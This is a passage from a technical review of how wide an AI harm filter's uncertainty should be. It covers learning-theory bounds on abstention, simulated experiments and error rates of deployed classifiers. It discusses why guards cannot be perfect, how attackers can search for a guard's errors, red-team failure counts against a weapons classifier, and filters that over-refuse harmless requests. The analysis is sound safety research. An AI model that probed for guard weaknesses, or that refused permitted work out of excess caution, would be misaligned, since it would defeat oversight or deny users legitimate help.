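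The disagreement coefficient describes how large this region is for hypotheses that are nearly right. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) defines it using all the hypotheses that differ from the truth on at most a share *r* of cases. The probability of their disagreement region is divided by *r*, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all *r* above some minimum, or 1 if the ratio never reaches 1. The ratio is larger when the hypotheses' errors overlap less. In the model with 1% errors, the ratio at *r* = 0.01 is 1 if all the hypotheses condemn the same actions and 39 if there are fifty with independent errors.

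The coefficient turns a bound on each hypothesis's errors into a bound on abstention:

1. A hypothesis that differs from the truth on more than a share *r* of cases survives *n* random labelled cases with probability at most (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is at most *e*^(−*rn*).
2. With *N* hypotheses, the chance that any such hypothesis survives is at most *N* × *e*^(−*rn*). Setting this equal to δ gives *r* = [ln *N* + ln(1/δ)] ÷ *n*.
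3. With probability at least 1 − δ, all survivors therefore differ from the truth on at most a share *r* of cases, and they disagree with one another on at most the coefficient times *r*.

With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 cases, *r* is 0.1%. A coefficient of 2 then limits abstention to 0.2%, while a coefficient of 100 allows 10%, which is worse than the general bound of 7%.

*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) gives a coefficient of 2 for simple thresholds. Suppose doses of a drug are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and harm begins at some unknown dose. A hypothesis that is wrong about at most a share *r* of doses puts the threshold within *r* of the true one, so the disagreement region has probability 2*r*. After 1,000 labelled doses, the only doses still in doubt are those between the highest known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful, which on average make up about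 0.2% of all doses.

Suppose instead that harm occurs within a single band of doses, which could be anywhere and could be very narrow. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that the coefficient has no upper limit if the true band has no width. In that case, a hypothesis with a band of width *r* is wrong about only a share *r* of doses, wherever the band lies. Together such bands cover every dose, so the disagreement region has probability 1 however small *r* is. Even after a million harmless doses, a narrow harmful band could lie between any two tested doses, so the filter refuses every untested dose.

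If a harmful band exists and covers a share *w* of doses, the coefficient is the larger of 4 and 1/*w*, so it is 100 for a band that covers 1%. Until somebody finds a harmful dose, the filter refuses nearly everything, and this lasts longer when harm is rarer. After that, every band still considered possible must contain the known harmful dose, so doubt remains only near the edges. Designers can shorten the period of near-total refusal only by finding a harmful example, which they may have to do in a simulation or a laboratory.

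The coefficient also rises with the number of features in each case. Wiener and colleagues report a coefficient within a factor of four of π√*k* for flat boundaries through the centre of a sphere in *k* dimensions, when cases are spread evenly over the sphere's surface and *r* is small enough. With 10,000 dimensions, π√*k* is 314, so hypotheses that are each wrong about one case in a thousand could disagree on something like 30% of cases. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives a bound on the coefficient for decision trees. Nobody has such a figure for the hypotheses that a language-model filter would need, so its refusal rates have to come from experiments.

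These results assume that one hypothesis gets every case right. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, drop this assumption. Their classifier keeps every hypothesis whose error rate on the data is close enough to the lowest, and answers only where these agree. The guarantee is weaker, because the classifier's answers match, with high probability, those of the best hypothesis on the list, which may itself be wrong. The bound on abstention has one part that shrinks roughly as 1/*n* and another proportional to the best hypothesis's error rate. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv prove that abstention falls this fast exactly when the disagreement coefficient grows very slowly as *r* shrinks. Because the second part of the bound doesn't shrink with more data, a filter with an imperfect list may keep refusing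 some requests however much data it has.

### The exchange rate between mistakes and "don't know"

In the "knows what it knows" framework, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, an adversary chooses the cases, whereas the cases so far have come at random. The learner must either answer correctly or say "don't know", and is then told the right answer. If it says "don't know" whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree, each "don't know" eliminates at least one of them. A learner that starts with *N* hypotheses therefore says "don't know" at most *N* − 1 times.

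Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that allowing even one mistake greatly reduces this number. With a million hypotheses, their method works roughly as follows:

1. For each case, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses are in the minority. If there are at least 1,000, it says "don't know". The right answer then eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so this happens at most 1,000 times.
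2. If the minority is smaller than 1,000, the learner answers with the majority. If this turns out to be wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses are left.
3. From then on, the learner says "don't know" at every disagreement, which happens fewer than 1,000 times.

The total is at most about 2,000, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers this bound to about 1,414. If the learner may make *k* mistakes, the general bound is (*k* + 1) × *N*^(1/(*k*+1)).

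| Mistakes allowed | Most "don't know" answers with a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The method resembles a cutoff on weight. If all the hypotheses start out equally probable, the learner at first ignores any minority of hypotheses with less than 0.1% of the total weight. Allowing a few mistakes seems to prevent many refusals, but this comparison counts every mistake the same. Sayedi and colleagues give the example of a list of about a million items, where each hypothesis calls exactly one item harmful. A learner allowed no mistakes can end up saying "don't know" about all but one of the items. A learner allowed one mistake can call everything harmless until it is wrong and never say "don't know", but in a harm filter that mistake is the harm the filter was supposed to prevent.

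Some very long lists of hypotheses, however, lead to few over-refusals. Suppose there are 100 ingredients, and a mixture is harmful if it contains at least one of an unknown group of bad ones. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, or about 10³⁰. A strict "knows what it knows" learner may have to say "don't know" an enormous number of times. But a filter that blocks every mixture with an ingredient not yet known to be safe, and then learns whether the mixture was harmful, can over-refuse at most 100 times, because each over-refusal shows that at least one more ingredient is safe. Its other refusals are correct, since those mixtures were harmful. The limit of 100 doesn't hold for a filter that gets no feedback on whether the mixtures it blocked were harmful.

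The bounds also assume that the truth is on the list. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) considers truths that differ from some listed hypothesis on up to *l* cases. If the learner may make fewer than *l* mistakes, an adversary can force it to abstain any number of times, even if the list contains only one hypothesis, because any new case could be an exception. If the learner may make at least *l* mistakes, the number of abstentions is finite. With a million hypotheses, two exceptions and four mistakes, the bound on mistakes plus abstentions is about 1,360.

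### Asking for help

A filter can send doubtful cases to a person instead of blocking them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can either act or ask a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all steps is the overall chance of avoiding it. The learner never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's choices. Its score is how far its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below the mentor's.

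The negative result covers any learner that asks the mentor on a share of steps that tends to zero. In the worst case, the learner's shortfall tends to 1, which means the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the range of possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and advice about one section gives no information about the others.

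Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the worst single choice carries a risk of one in 20,000. A learner that has asked about 1,000 of the sections must guess in the other 9,000. It guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps, with an average risk of one in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about *e*^(−11.25), or one in 77,000. A filter with T = 0.05 would have allowed all of these actions.

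Plaut and colleagues also prove that both the shortfall and the share of steps on which the learner asks can fall to zero under two assumptions. The first, which they call local generalization, is that doing what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. This means either that an adversary can force only a limited number of mistakes on a good learner of that class, or that the class has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many patterns of answers it can produce) and the inputs are not too concentrated on particular points. Local generalization alone is not enough, because it also holds in the example with many sections.

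The learner keeps a weighted collection of policies and usually follows one of them. It occasionally asks the mentor for help at random and uses the answers to update the weights. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in any sufficiently similar situation. The updates make mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm each mistake can do.

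Like the imitation system with limited querying, this learner needs a competent mentor. It doesn't need a prior or a posterior, but the mentor's policy must still be in the class, so a form of realizability remains. The guaranteed rates are also slow. If one number describes each situation, the bound on the share of steps where the learner asks a question falls roughly as the sixth root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps. With ten numbers, it takes about four trillion times as many. These are worst-case bounds and a real system might do much better, but they give designers little basis for promising that a filter will soon stop needing supervision.

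### Rules that no program can check

A filter may have to refuse harmless outputs because its policy is undecidable, as well as because it is uncertain about the world. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a policy that specifies exactly which outputs are forbidden. The policy is decidable if some program can always determine in finite time whether an output is forbidden. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on every program that would ever perform a certain harmful action is not. A program might first run some other computation and perform the action only if that computation finishes, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computation will finish.

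A November 2026 proof shows that if a language model can produce every finite string and the policy is undecidable, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. If the guard wrongly blocked only a finite number, adding a list of those exceptions would turn it into a program that decides the policy, which is impossible.

A guard can wrongly block infinitely many strings and still rarely err in actual use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any distribution of outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks a permitted output with a probability as small as one likes. For example, some finite collection of strings accounts for more than 99.9% of a model's outputs. A guard that passes the permitted strings in that collection and blocks everything else would have an over-refusal rate below 0.1%. But if the policy is undecidable,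 no single program can construct such a guard for every finite collection.

The theorem also does not apply to a model whose outputs have a maximum length. Such a model has finitely many forbidden outputs, so a perfect guard exists in principle, although it may be very hard to find or run. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee of perfect filtering but gives no minimum refusal rate for any deployed system. A guard with a low average error rate still gives little protection against an attacker who searches for its errors.

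Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking a program's actions as it runs, instead of predicting them from its text. A monitor that sees every action and can stop it before it happens can enforce a ban on listed actions perfectly. But the designers must be able to list the harmful actions in advance, and the monitor cannot help with an action that looks ordinary and does harm only through its later consequences.

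## Experiments in which the set can be widened or narrowed

Worst-case bounds give little idea of how often a particular filter will refuse. Some researchers have therefore built small test worlds where they know the true hypothesis, so they can change the cutoff and count the harms. Others have tested credal sets on labelled data, where wider sets give vaguer predictions.

### The exploding bandit

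In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested several filters on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options ("arms") and receives a random reward. Their bandit has ten arms, each with ten features that are either on or off. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its "on" features that count, and actual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent can see the features but has to infer the hidden vector from its rewards. The 1,024 possible vectors are the hypotheses. They have equal prior weight, and the true one is always among them.

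If a single reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This rule imitates cases where something the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The limit is the average reward that the best arm can be expected to offer, which works out at about 4.1. An arm's probability of harm then depends on how many paying features it has:

| Paying features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
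| Probability of an explosion | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

The agent chooses arms at random, with a preference for those it expects to give high rewards, which are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the filter refuses all ten arms.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of filter at several values of T. One used a posterior cutoff, with α ranging from near 0 to near 1. Two others used the product rule and the posterior average. The fourth, which they call the "cheating" filter, used the true hidden vector, which no real filter would have.

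With α near 0, the posterior cutoff refused almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, even at the higher thresholds. With α near 1, it rarely refused and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at T = 0.1 reward fell again at high α because too many episodes ended early. At intermediate values of α, the filter performed much like the posterior average. It had more explosions and less reward than averaging in some settings and the opposite in others, so the experiment gives no general reason to prefer either. The product rule was about as cautious as a posterior cutoff with a low α.

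Even the cheating filter, which never misses a harm, had many explosions at T = 0.1, because T applies to one action at a time. With a limit of 4.1, the riskiest arm it allows has a 1.7% chance of exploding, so 25 pulls of that arm carry a 35% chance of an explosion. The explosion counts therefore depend on the choice of T as well as the quality of the filter.

The equal priors explain much of the caution at low α. If α is below 1/1,024, the set at the first step contains every hypothesis, including the one under which all ten features add reward. At any T between about 0.02 and 0.13, the filter then allows only arms with at most two features on, which are about 5% of arms. In 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms qualifies, and the episode ends before the agent has learned anything. The product rule leads to the same first decision, because with equal weights the largest product comes from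 the hypothesis that assigns the highest probability of harm. An averaging filter with T = 0.1 allows arms with up to four features on and ends fewer than 1% of episodes at the first step.

At α = 0.1, only ten of the 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses enter the set at the first step, and how the program breaks ties determines which ten. If it listed the vectors in binary order, for example, the first ten would contain at most three ones each. None of them could give any arm a harm probability above 0.13, so the filter would initially fail to account for the worst dangers.

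A wide set also has little time to narrow. A hypothesis that is wrong by 1 about an arm's average reward loses about half a nat of log-likelihood each time the agent pulls that arm. It becomes a thousand times less likely relative to the truth after about 14 pulls, which is more than half an episode. With longer episodes, the filter might therefore refuse less often at low values of α, provided that it allowed enough actions for the agent to learn from.

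### How often the upper probability was high enough

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the upper probability was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For this test, the agent chose arms uniformly at random in 10,000 episodes without refusals or early endings. The theorem on posterior cutoffs guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, here 1/1,024. This lower bound is 90% at α = 0.0001 and 49% at α = 0.0005. It is zero or below once α reaches 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

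For larger values of α, the measured frequency was well above the guarantee. But this average includes many fairly safe arms, whose risk is easy to overestimate. Among arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, filters with a large α usually underestimated the risk. A designer who looked only at the overall frequency could therefore think a filter was cautious when it was underestimating most of the serious risks.

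### An imitator with a very low cutoff

Cohen and colleagues test a much lower α in a simulation where the system can ask for help. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each choice. That makes twelve unknown probabilities and 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the travel agent. The imitator takes over the recommendations but asks the travel agent when its models disagree. A client quits once the recommendations they have received are more than a hundred times as probable under some other set of tastes as under their own.

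With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Clients make requests on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked a question on about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

The number of questions is close to what one would expect from how long wrong models survive. If a client wants "yes" a third of the time, a model that puts the figure at two-thirds loses 0.23 nats with each answer from the travel agent. Its weight falls to 10⁻¹⁴ of the true model's after about 140 answers, or 420 for three clients. With α = 10⁻⁷, the same calculation gives 210. The lower cutoff therefore only doubles the number of questions, and it limits the chance of losing the true model from the set to about five in a billion, compared with about 5% at the higher cutoff.

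The theoretical bound of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ on the sum of the cubed query probabilities does not help predict this, because the sum cannot exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asks at every step.

This problem suits the method because each answer counts against a large share of the wrong models, and no wrong model matches the truth up to a particular moment and then departs from it. Even here, the imitator was slow to reach the travel agent's probabilities on the rarer requests. After 1,000 steps in one run, it gave one recommendation for the second client a probability of 0.11, while the travel agent's probability was 0.22, because some model in the set still assigned it a probability that low. Cohen and colleagues report results for only one α, so the simulation shows that a very wide set can be workable, but not how the number of questions changes with width.

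### Leaving two possible worlds unweighted

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that averages over hypotheses with an infra-Bayesian agent whose set has just two members. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities and choose the action with the best worst-case expected result across them. The experiment measures how much worse the infra-Bayesian agent does when its extra caution turns out to be unnecessary, but it doesn't widen the set by degrees.

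One arm of the bandit gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, pulling the better arm also occasionally loses 1,000. The reported losses imply a 1% chance of this per pull and runs of 100 steps. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both a safe and a risky world possible without assigning them probabilities, while the Bayesian agent gives the risky world a prior probability and averages over the two. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

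| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Set of two worlds | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Average, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Average, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Set of two worlds | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Average, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In a risky world, each pull of the trap loses 10 on average, while the better arm yields only 0.4 more per pull than the other. An averaging agent that knows which arm is which therefore avoids the trap whenever it assigns more than 4% probability to the risky world. Using the set protects a designer who cannot tell whether the right probability is above or below 4%, but for a designer who is confident that it is well below 4%, using the set multiplies regret by about a hundred.

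The set agent's regret of 39.6 in safe worlds means that it typically chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It therefore collected hardly any evidence that the better arm was safe. A harm filter has the same problem if its refusals prevent it from collecting evidence.

In another test by Aryal and colleagues, each arm's chance of giving a reward can change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, and its worst possible regret is lower than that of Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme case. However, Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pick the second arm. A moderate prior would therefore have been enough in this case.

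### Driving past a hazard that has not yet caused a crash

A likelihood-ratio cutoff gives more control over the width of the range of harm probabilities, because the range shrinks as observations arrive. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tests such a cutoff on a simulated car that can take a short road or a long detour. The short road crosses three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. Its average reward is still higher, at 20.4 compared with 14 for the detour.

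The car plans its route from a fixed record of past observations. If nobody has crashed in *k* observations of a square, the best-fitting crash probability is 0. The likelihood-ratio cutoff λ (which the paper writes as α) also admits every crash probability up to

1 − λ^(1/*k*)

With λ = 0.15, this upper probability is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. It falls to 0.05 after 37 crash-free observations at λ = 0.15 and after 90 at λ = 0.01.

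Löhr and colleagues compared three planners. The first maximized the average reward under the best-fitting crash probabilities and took the short road nearly every time. The second used the same probabilities but minimized the average loss in the worst 10% of drives. It also took the short road as long as the data contained no crash, because the best-fitting probability of a crash was then zero. The third applied the same worst-10% rule to the credal set and never crashed, however few observations it had. On a larger map, the second planner needed 167 observations of each hazardous square before it reliably chose the detour, while the third chose it from the first observation.

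The credal set also overstates the danger of the detour. Each ordinary square has 1,000 crash-free observations and an upper crash probability of 0.0019, so the upper probability of a crash over the detour's 25 squares is 4.6%. With only 100 observations per square, it would be 38%. With the original data, lowering λ from 0.15 to 0.10 would raise it from 4.6% to 5.6%. In either case, a filter with a 5% limit for the whole drive would refuse the detour too, although it is perfectly safe. The set therefore works well here partly because there is so much data on the safe alternative.

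### Coverage and width on human labels

Checking whether a credal set contains the right probabilities takes more than one label per item, because a single label does not show how probable the other labels were. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) used three datasets in which several people labelled each item, and treated the share of people choosing each label as the true distribution. ChaosNLI has 100 answers per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes. QualityMRI contains medical scans that radiologists rated for quality.

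Each set comes from 20 neural networks, each trained until its likelihood reached a chosen fraction of the best network's likelihood. The set contains every distribution in which each label's probability lies between the lowest and highest that the networks give it. Coverage is the share of items whose human distribution lies inside the set, and width here is the average gap between the highest and lowest probability of a label.

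| λ | ChaosNLI coverage | ChaosNLI width | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 width | QualityMRI coverage | QualityMRI width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.24 | 50% | 0.05 | 50% | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 26% | 0.26 | 54% | 0.08 | 51% | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.37 | 58% | 0.11 | 61% | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 56% | 0.51 | 63% | 0.14 | 68% | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 71% | 0.64 | 68% | 0.18 | 75% | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.69 | 75% | 0.23 | 80% | 0.74 |
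| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Coverage rises with width on all three datasets, but the width needed for a given coverage varies a great deal. At λ = 0.2, the sets for CIFAR-10 are about a third as wide as those for the other two datasets, and their coverage is only slightly lower. The networks are much better at classifying the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the networks that fit reasonably well agree more often. A cutoff that works on one task may therefore be far too loose or too strict on another. A fifth of the scans have human distributions outside the set even at λ = 0.2, where the average range for a label covers three-quarters of the scale. If one of the labels stood for harm, a filter using these sets at T = 0.05 would refuse nearly everything.

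The set also depends on how the designer searches for its members. Ordinary training produces networks that cluster around the best fit, so Löhr and colleagues start each network nearly certain of a different label. They report that smaller starting biases gave lower coverage on ChaosNLI, and that results stabilized only with about 20 networks. Two designers could use the same λ and get quite different refusal rates because one searched more thoroughly.

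Coverage also depends on how the set is built from the networks' predictions. For an ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10, coverage is 45% if the set includes every distribution within the networks' range for each label, but 0% if it includes only weighted averages of their predictions. The width is 0.04 for both sets. A harm filter that checks the probability of a single label would refuse the same cases with either set.

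### Recognising unfamiliar cases

A filter should be more cautious about cases unlike anything in its training data. Löhr and colleagues tested whether a set's uncertainty could distinguish familiar images, which were CIFAR-10 photographs, from unfamiliar ones. Their score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the score fell as the set widened, from 0.95 at λ = 1 to 0.86 at λ = 0.6 and 0.58 at λ = 0.2. With the widest sets, uncertainty was high for nearly every image, so it barely indicated which ones were unfamiliar. A filter that used those sets would refuse more often without concentrating its refusals on unfamiliar cases.

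In 2026, Löhr and colleagues changed how the set widens. Their new method measures the local evidence *e* for each case by adding up its similarity to similar training examples. If all of this evidence points to harmless outcomes, the upper probability of harm is 1 − λ^(1/*e*), the same formula as for the car. At λ = 0.95, this probability is 0.005 when *e* is 10, 0.05 when *e* is 1, and 0.40 when *e* is 0.1. A filter can therefore allow familiar cases and refuse unfamiliar ones at the same cutoff.

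The difference was largest on medical images, where the methods were trained on pictures of blood cells and tested on breast scans. The new method scored 0.98 at λ = 0.95, while the six other methods scored between 0.001 and 0.10, far worse than guessing. The other methods' sets nearly always showed more uncertainty on the familiar blood cells than on the scans, so a filter built on them would have been less cautious with unfamiliar inputs than with familiar ones. One of the six was the method from *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), which adjusts the outputs of a single network as far as the likelihood cutoff allows, instead of training many networks. It needs much less computation than an ensemble, but it scored only 0.10.

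Löhr and colleagues also varied λ from 0 to 1 on two sets of medical images, using their rule that guards against the worst losses. At λ = 1, average performance on clean images was best, but the worst losses were higher and grew quickly as the images became more corrupted. As λ approached 0, the predictions became nearly uniform whatever the image showed, which kept the worst losses low but made average performance much worse. A filter that relied on such uniform predictions would refuse every case if 1 divided by the number of labels exceeded T.

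### What the caution costs in a simulated clinic

A simulated triage task by Löhr and colleagues penalizes some errors more than others. Each patient is healthy, has flu or has sepsis, and the system can send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty is 20 for sending a patient with sepsis home and 8 for admitting a healthy person. The training data contain only about six patients with sepsis who have unusual symptoms.

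A neural network that minimized expected cost had an average cost of 1.63, but its worst cases averaged 10.2. With the locally adjusted set at λ = 0.95, the average cost rose to 1.97 and the average for the worst cases fell to 6.7. An ensemble-based set with the same decision rule also reduced the worst costs, but its average cost was roughly three times as high because it sent nearly every patient to intensive care. With about 30 of the unusual cases in the training data instead of six, the ensemble no longer did this, and the two sets performed almost equally well.

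Both sets made the filters cautious about the dangerous patients, but the ensemble's set was also wide for most harmless ones. A designer who compared the filters only by how many serious cases they caught would have missed this.

### Scoring a classifier that can abstain

Older work on credal classifiers varies the width more simply. The naive credal classifier replaces one prior with a set of priors and gives them a combined strength *s*, measured in imaginary past cases. If *n* real cases include *h* harmful ones, the basic range for the probability of harm runs from *h* ÷ (*n* + *s*) to (*h* + *s*) ÷ (*n* + *s*). With 20 harmless cases, the upper probability is 0.048 at *s* = 1 and 0.091 at *s* = 2. At T = 0.05, a filter would allow the next case with the narrower set and refuse it with the wider one. The full classifier calculates such ranges for each feature of a case and names a single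 label only if that label beats all others under every prior. Otherwise it returns several labels, which is a partial abstention.

Plain accuracy can't score answers that contain more than one label, so researchers use discounted accuracy. A correct single label earns 1 point, and two labels that include the correct one earn half a point. Utility-discounted versions raise the half point to 0.65 or 0.80, on the grounds that narrowing the answer to two labels is more useful than picking one of them at random. Suppose a classifier gives a single label in 80% of cases and is right in 90% of those, and that its two-label answers always include the right one. Its score is 0.82, 0.85 or 0.88, depending on whether a two-label answer earns 0.5, 0.65 or 0.80. A classifier that always gives a single label and is right 84% of the time scores 0.84 on all three measures, which is higher than the first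 of those scores but lower than the other two.

The best width therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth. These scores also treat all wrong answers alike, but a harm filter needs separate penalties for blocking a harmless action and allowing a dangerous one. Two filters can have the same discounted accuracy even if one's errors are all missed harms and the other's are all over-refusals.

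Some newer methods build a credal set around an already trained classifier. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which compares a new case with past labelled ones and scores each possible label from 0 to 1 for how well it fits. Each label's score becomes its upper probability in the credal set, except that the best-fitting label gets 1. In the paper's tests, uncertainty measures based on the whole set often ranked cases for abstention better than a count of the labels scoring above one threshold.

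With *n* past cases, no label's score can be lower than 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so a filter built this way with T = 0.001 and fewer than 999 past cases would refuse everything. The guarantee covers all cases together, so at T = 0.05 the filter wrongly allows a harmful case in at most 5% of all cases. If only 1% of cases are harmful, the filter could allow every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Chau and colleagues also prove that, for common versions of the method that predict a number instead of a label, the credal set is the same for every input. A filter that predicted the severity of harm this way couldn't use the set's width to tell risky cases from safe ones.

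A model's reported width can also change for reasons unrelated to the harm in question. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that answer multiple-choice medical questions and assign probability to both single answers and groups of answers. If a model's raw values add up to more than 1, the program scales them down. In one worked example, increasing only the raw value of answer A reduces both the width and the upper probability of answer C from 0.5 to 0.4. If C stood for harm and T were 0.45, the filter would switch from refusing to allowing, although the model's raw value for the group containing C had not changed.

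### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Harm is common in all of these test worlds. An arm of the exploding bandit with three features that yield reward has a 13% chance of exploding, and each hazardous square on the small map causes a crash one time in ten. We can learn little about much rarer events, even from thousands of trials. If 10,000 episodes pass without an explosion, the true rate per episode could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). None of the 60 clients in the imitation study's 20 runs quit, which is compatible with a true quitting rate of nearly 5%.

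Under the formula from the driving task, with λ = 0.15, a stricter filter would need about 1.9 million harmless observations of the same kind of action to bring the upper probability down to one in a million. The car has only a few kinds of square to learn about, but a chatbot's replies vary so much that the designer must first decide which ones count as the same kind.

In the exploding bandit and travel agency experiments, realizability holds by construction, so they give no evidence about what happens when it fails. The agents also learn immediately whether a reward was too high or what the demonstrator would have done, whereas psychological harm to a chatbot user may appear weeks later or never be recorded.

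Using human labels avoids the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list, but the labels are too coarse to check small probabilities. If one person in 200 would choose a certain label, there is a 61% chance that none of 100 annotators will choose it. The benchmark then records its true probability as 0. A set that gives the label a probability of 0 would count as correct, even though a filter with T = 0.001 ought to refuse.

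## What deployed harm filters show about refusals and misses

Deployed filters handle far more requests than any experiment, so data from their use could show how often rare failures occur. But as of December 2026, no developer appears to have documented a deployed filter that uses a credal set. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes one, but its gate exists only as a specification. The published error rates come from filters that act on a single score, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of a credal set's width.

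### One score and a threshold

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines a guardrail as a function that accepts or rejects a language model's output. The definition covers moderation services, trained classifiers and systems that reason about a policy. Typically, a classifier produces a score and the filter refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. The model may also decline a request by itself, and then no score is visible from outside.

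One of the best-documented examples is Anthropic's filter against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe, which is a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal activations, scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a small language model trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the filter combines the two:

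final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are on a log-odds scale. Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because a high probe score leads only to a closer look.

Such scores need not be accurate probabilities, but *ProbGuard* (2026) proposes a guardrail whose scores are meant to be. It reads the start of a response and estimates the probability that the rest will be unsafe. It is trained on many sampled continuations, so if 3 out of 100 were unsafe, the training target would be 0.03. The resulting score captures uncertainty about what the model will write next, but not disagreement between hypotheses about what causes harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) also uses a single estimate of the situation, and only notes that a version with a set of estimates would plan for the worst case.

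### Error rates on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of Anthropic's filter. To look for misses, they had testers try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An approach that worked on more than five counted as a serious failure.

| Version | Live queries refused | Serious failures found | Failures per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 |
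| One classifier that reads both | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 |

Reading the question and answer together roughly halved both rates. Moving a threshold cannot reduce both, because it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The improvement in the last row could be due to chance. If the newest version were no better than the oldest, testers would find one failure or none in it about 15% of the time, given the 14 failures found in the two versions together.

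The refusal rates are per query and count refusals of both harmful and harmless queries. They also partly reflect the designers' choice to set the earlier versions' thresholds so that the classifiers would flag about 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The failure rates count successful approaches per test query, so they don't give the share of harmful requests that get through. To measure that share, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 stored exchanges from testers. The best probe, used alone with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, let about 1.4% of these attempts succeed.

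### Harmless refusals for each harmful request

Even a low refusal rate can produce many over-refusals if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a filter refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses about 50 harmless ones for the single harmful request it receives. In general,

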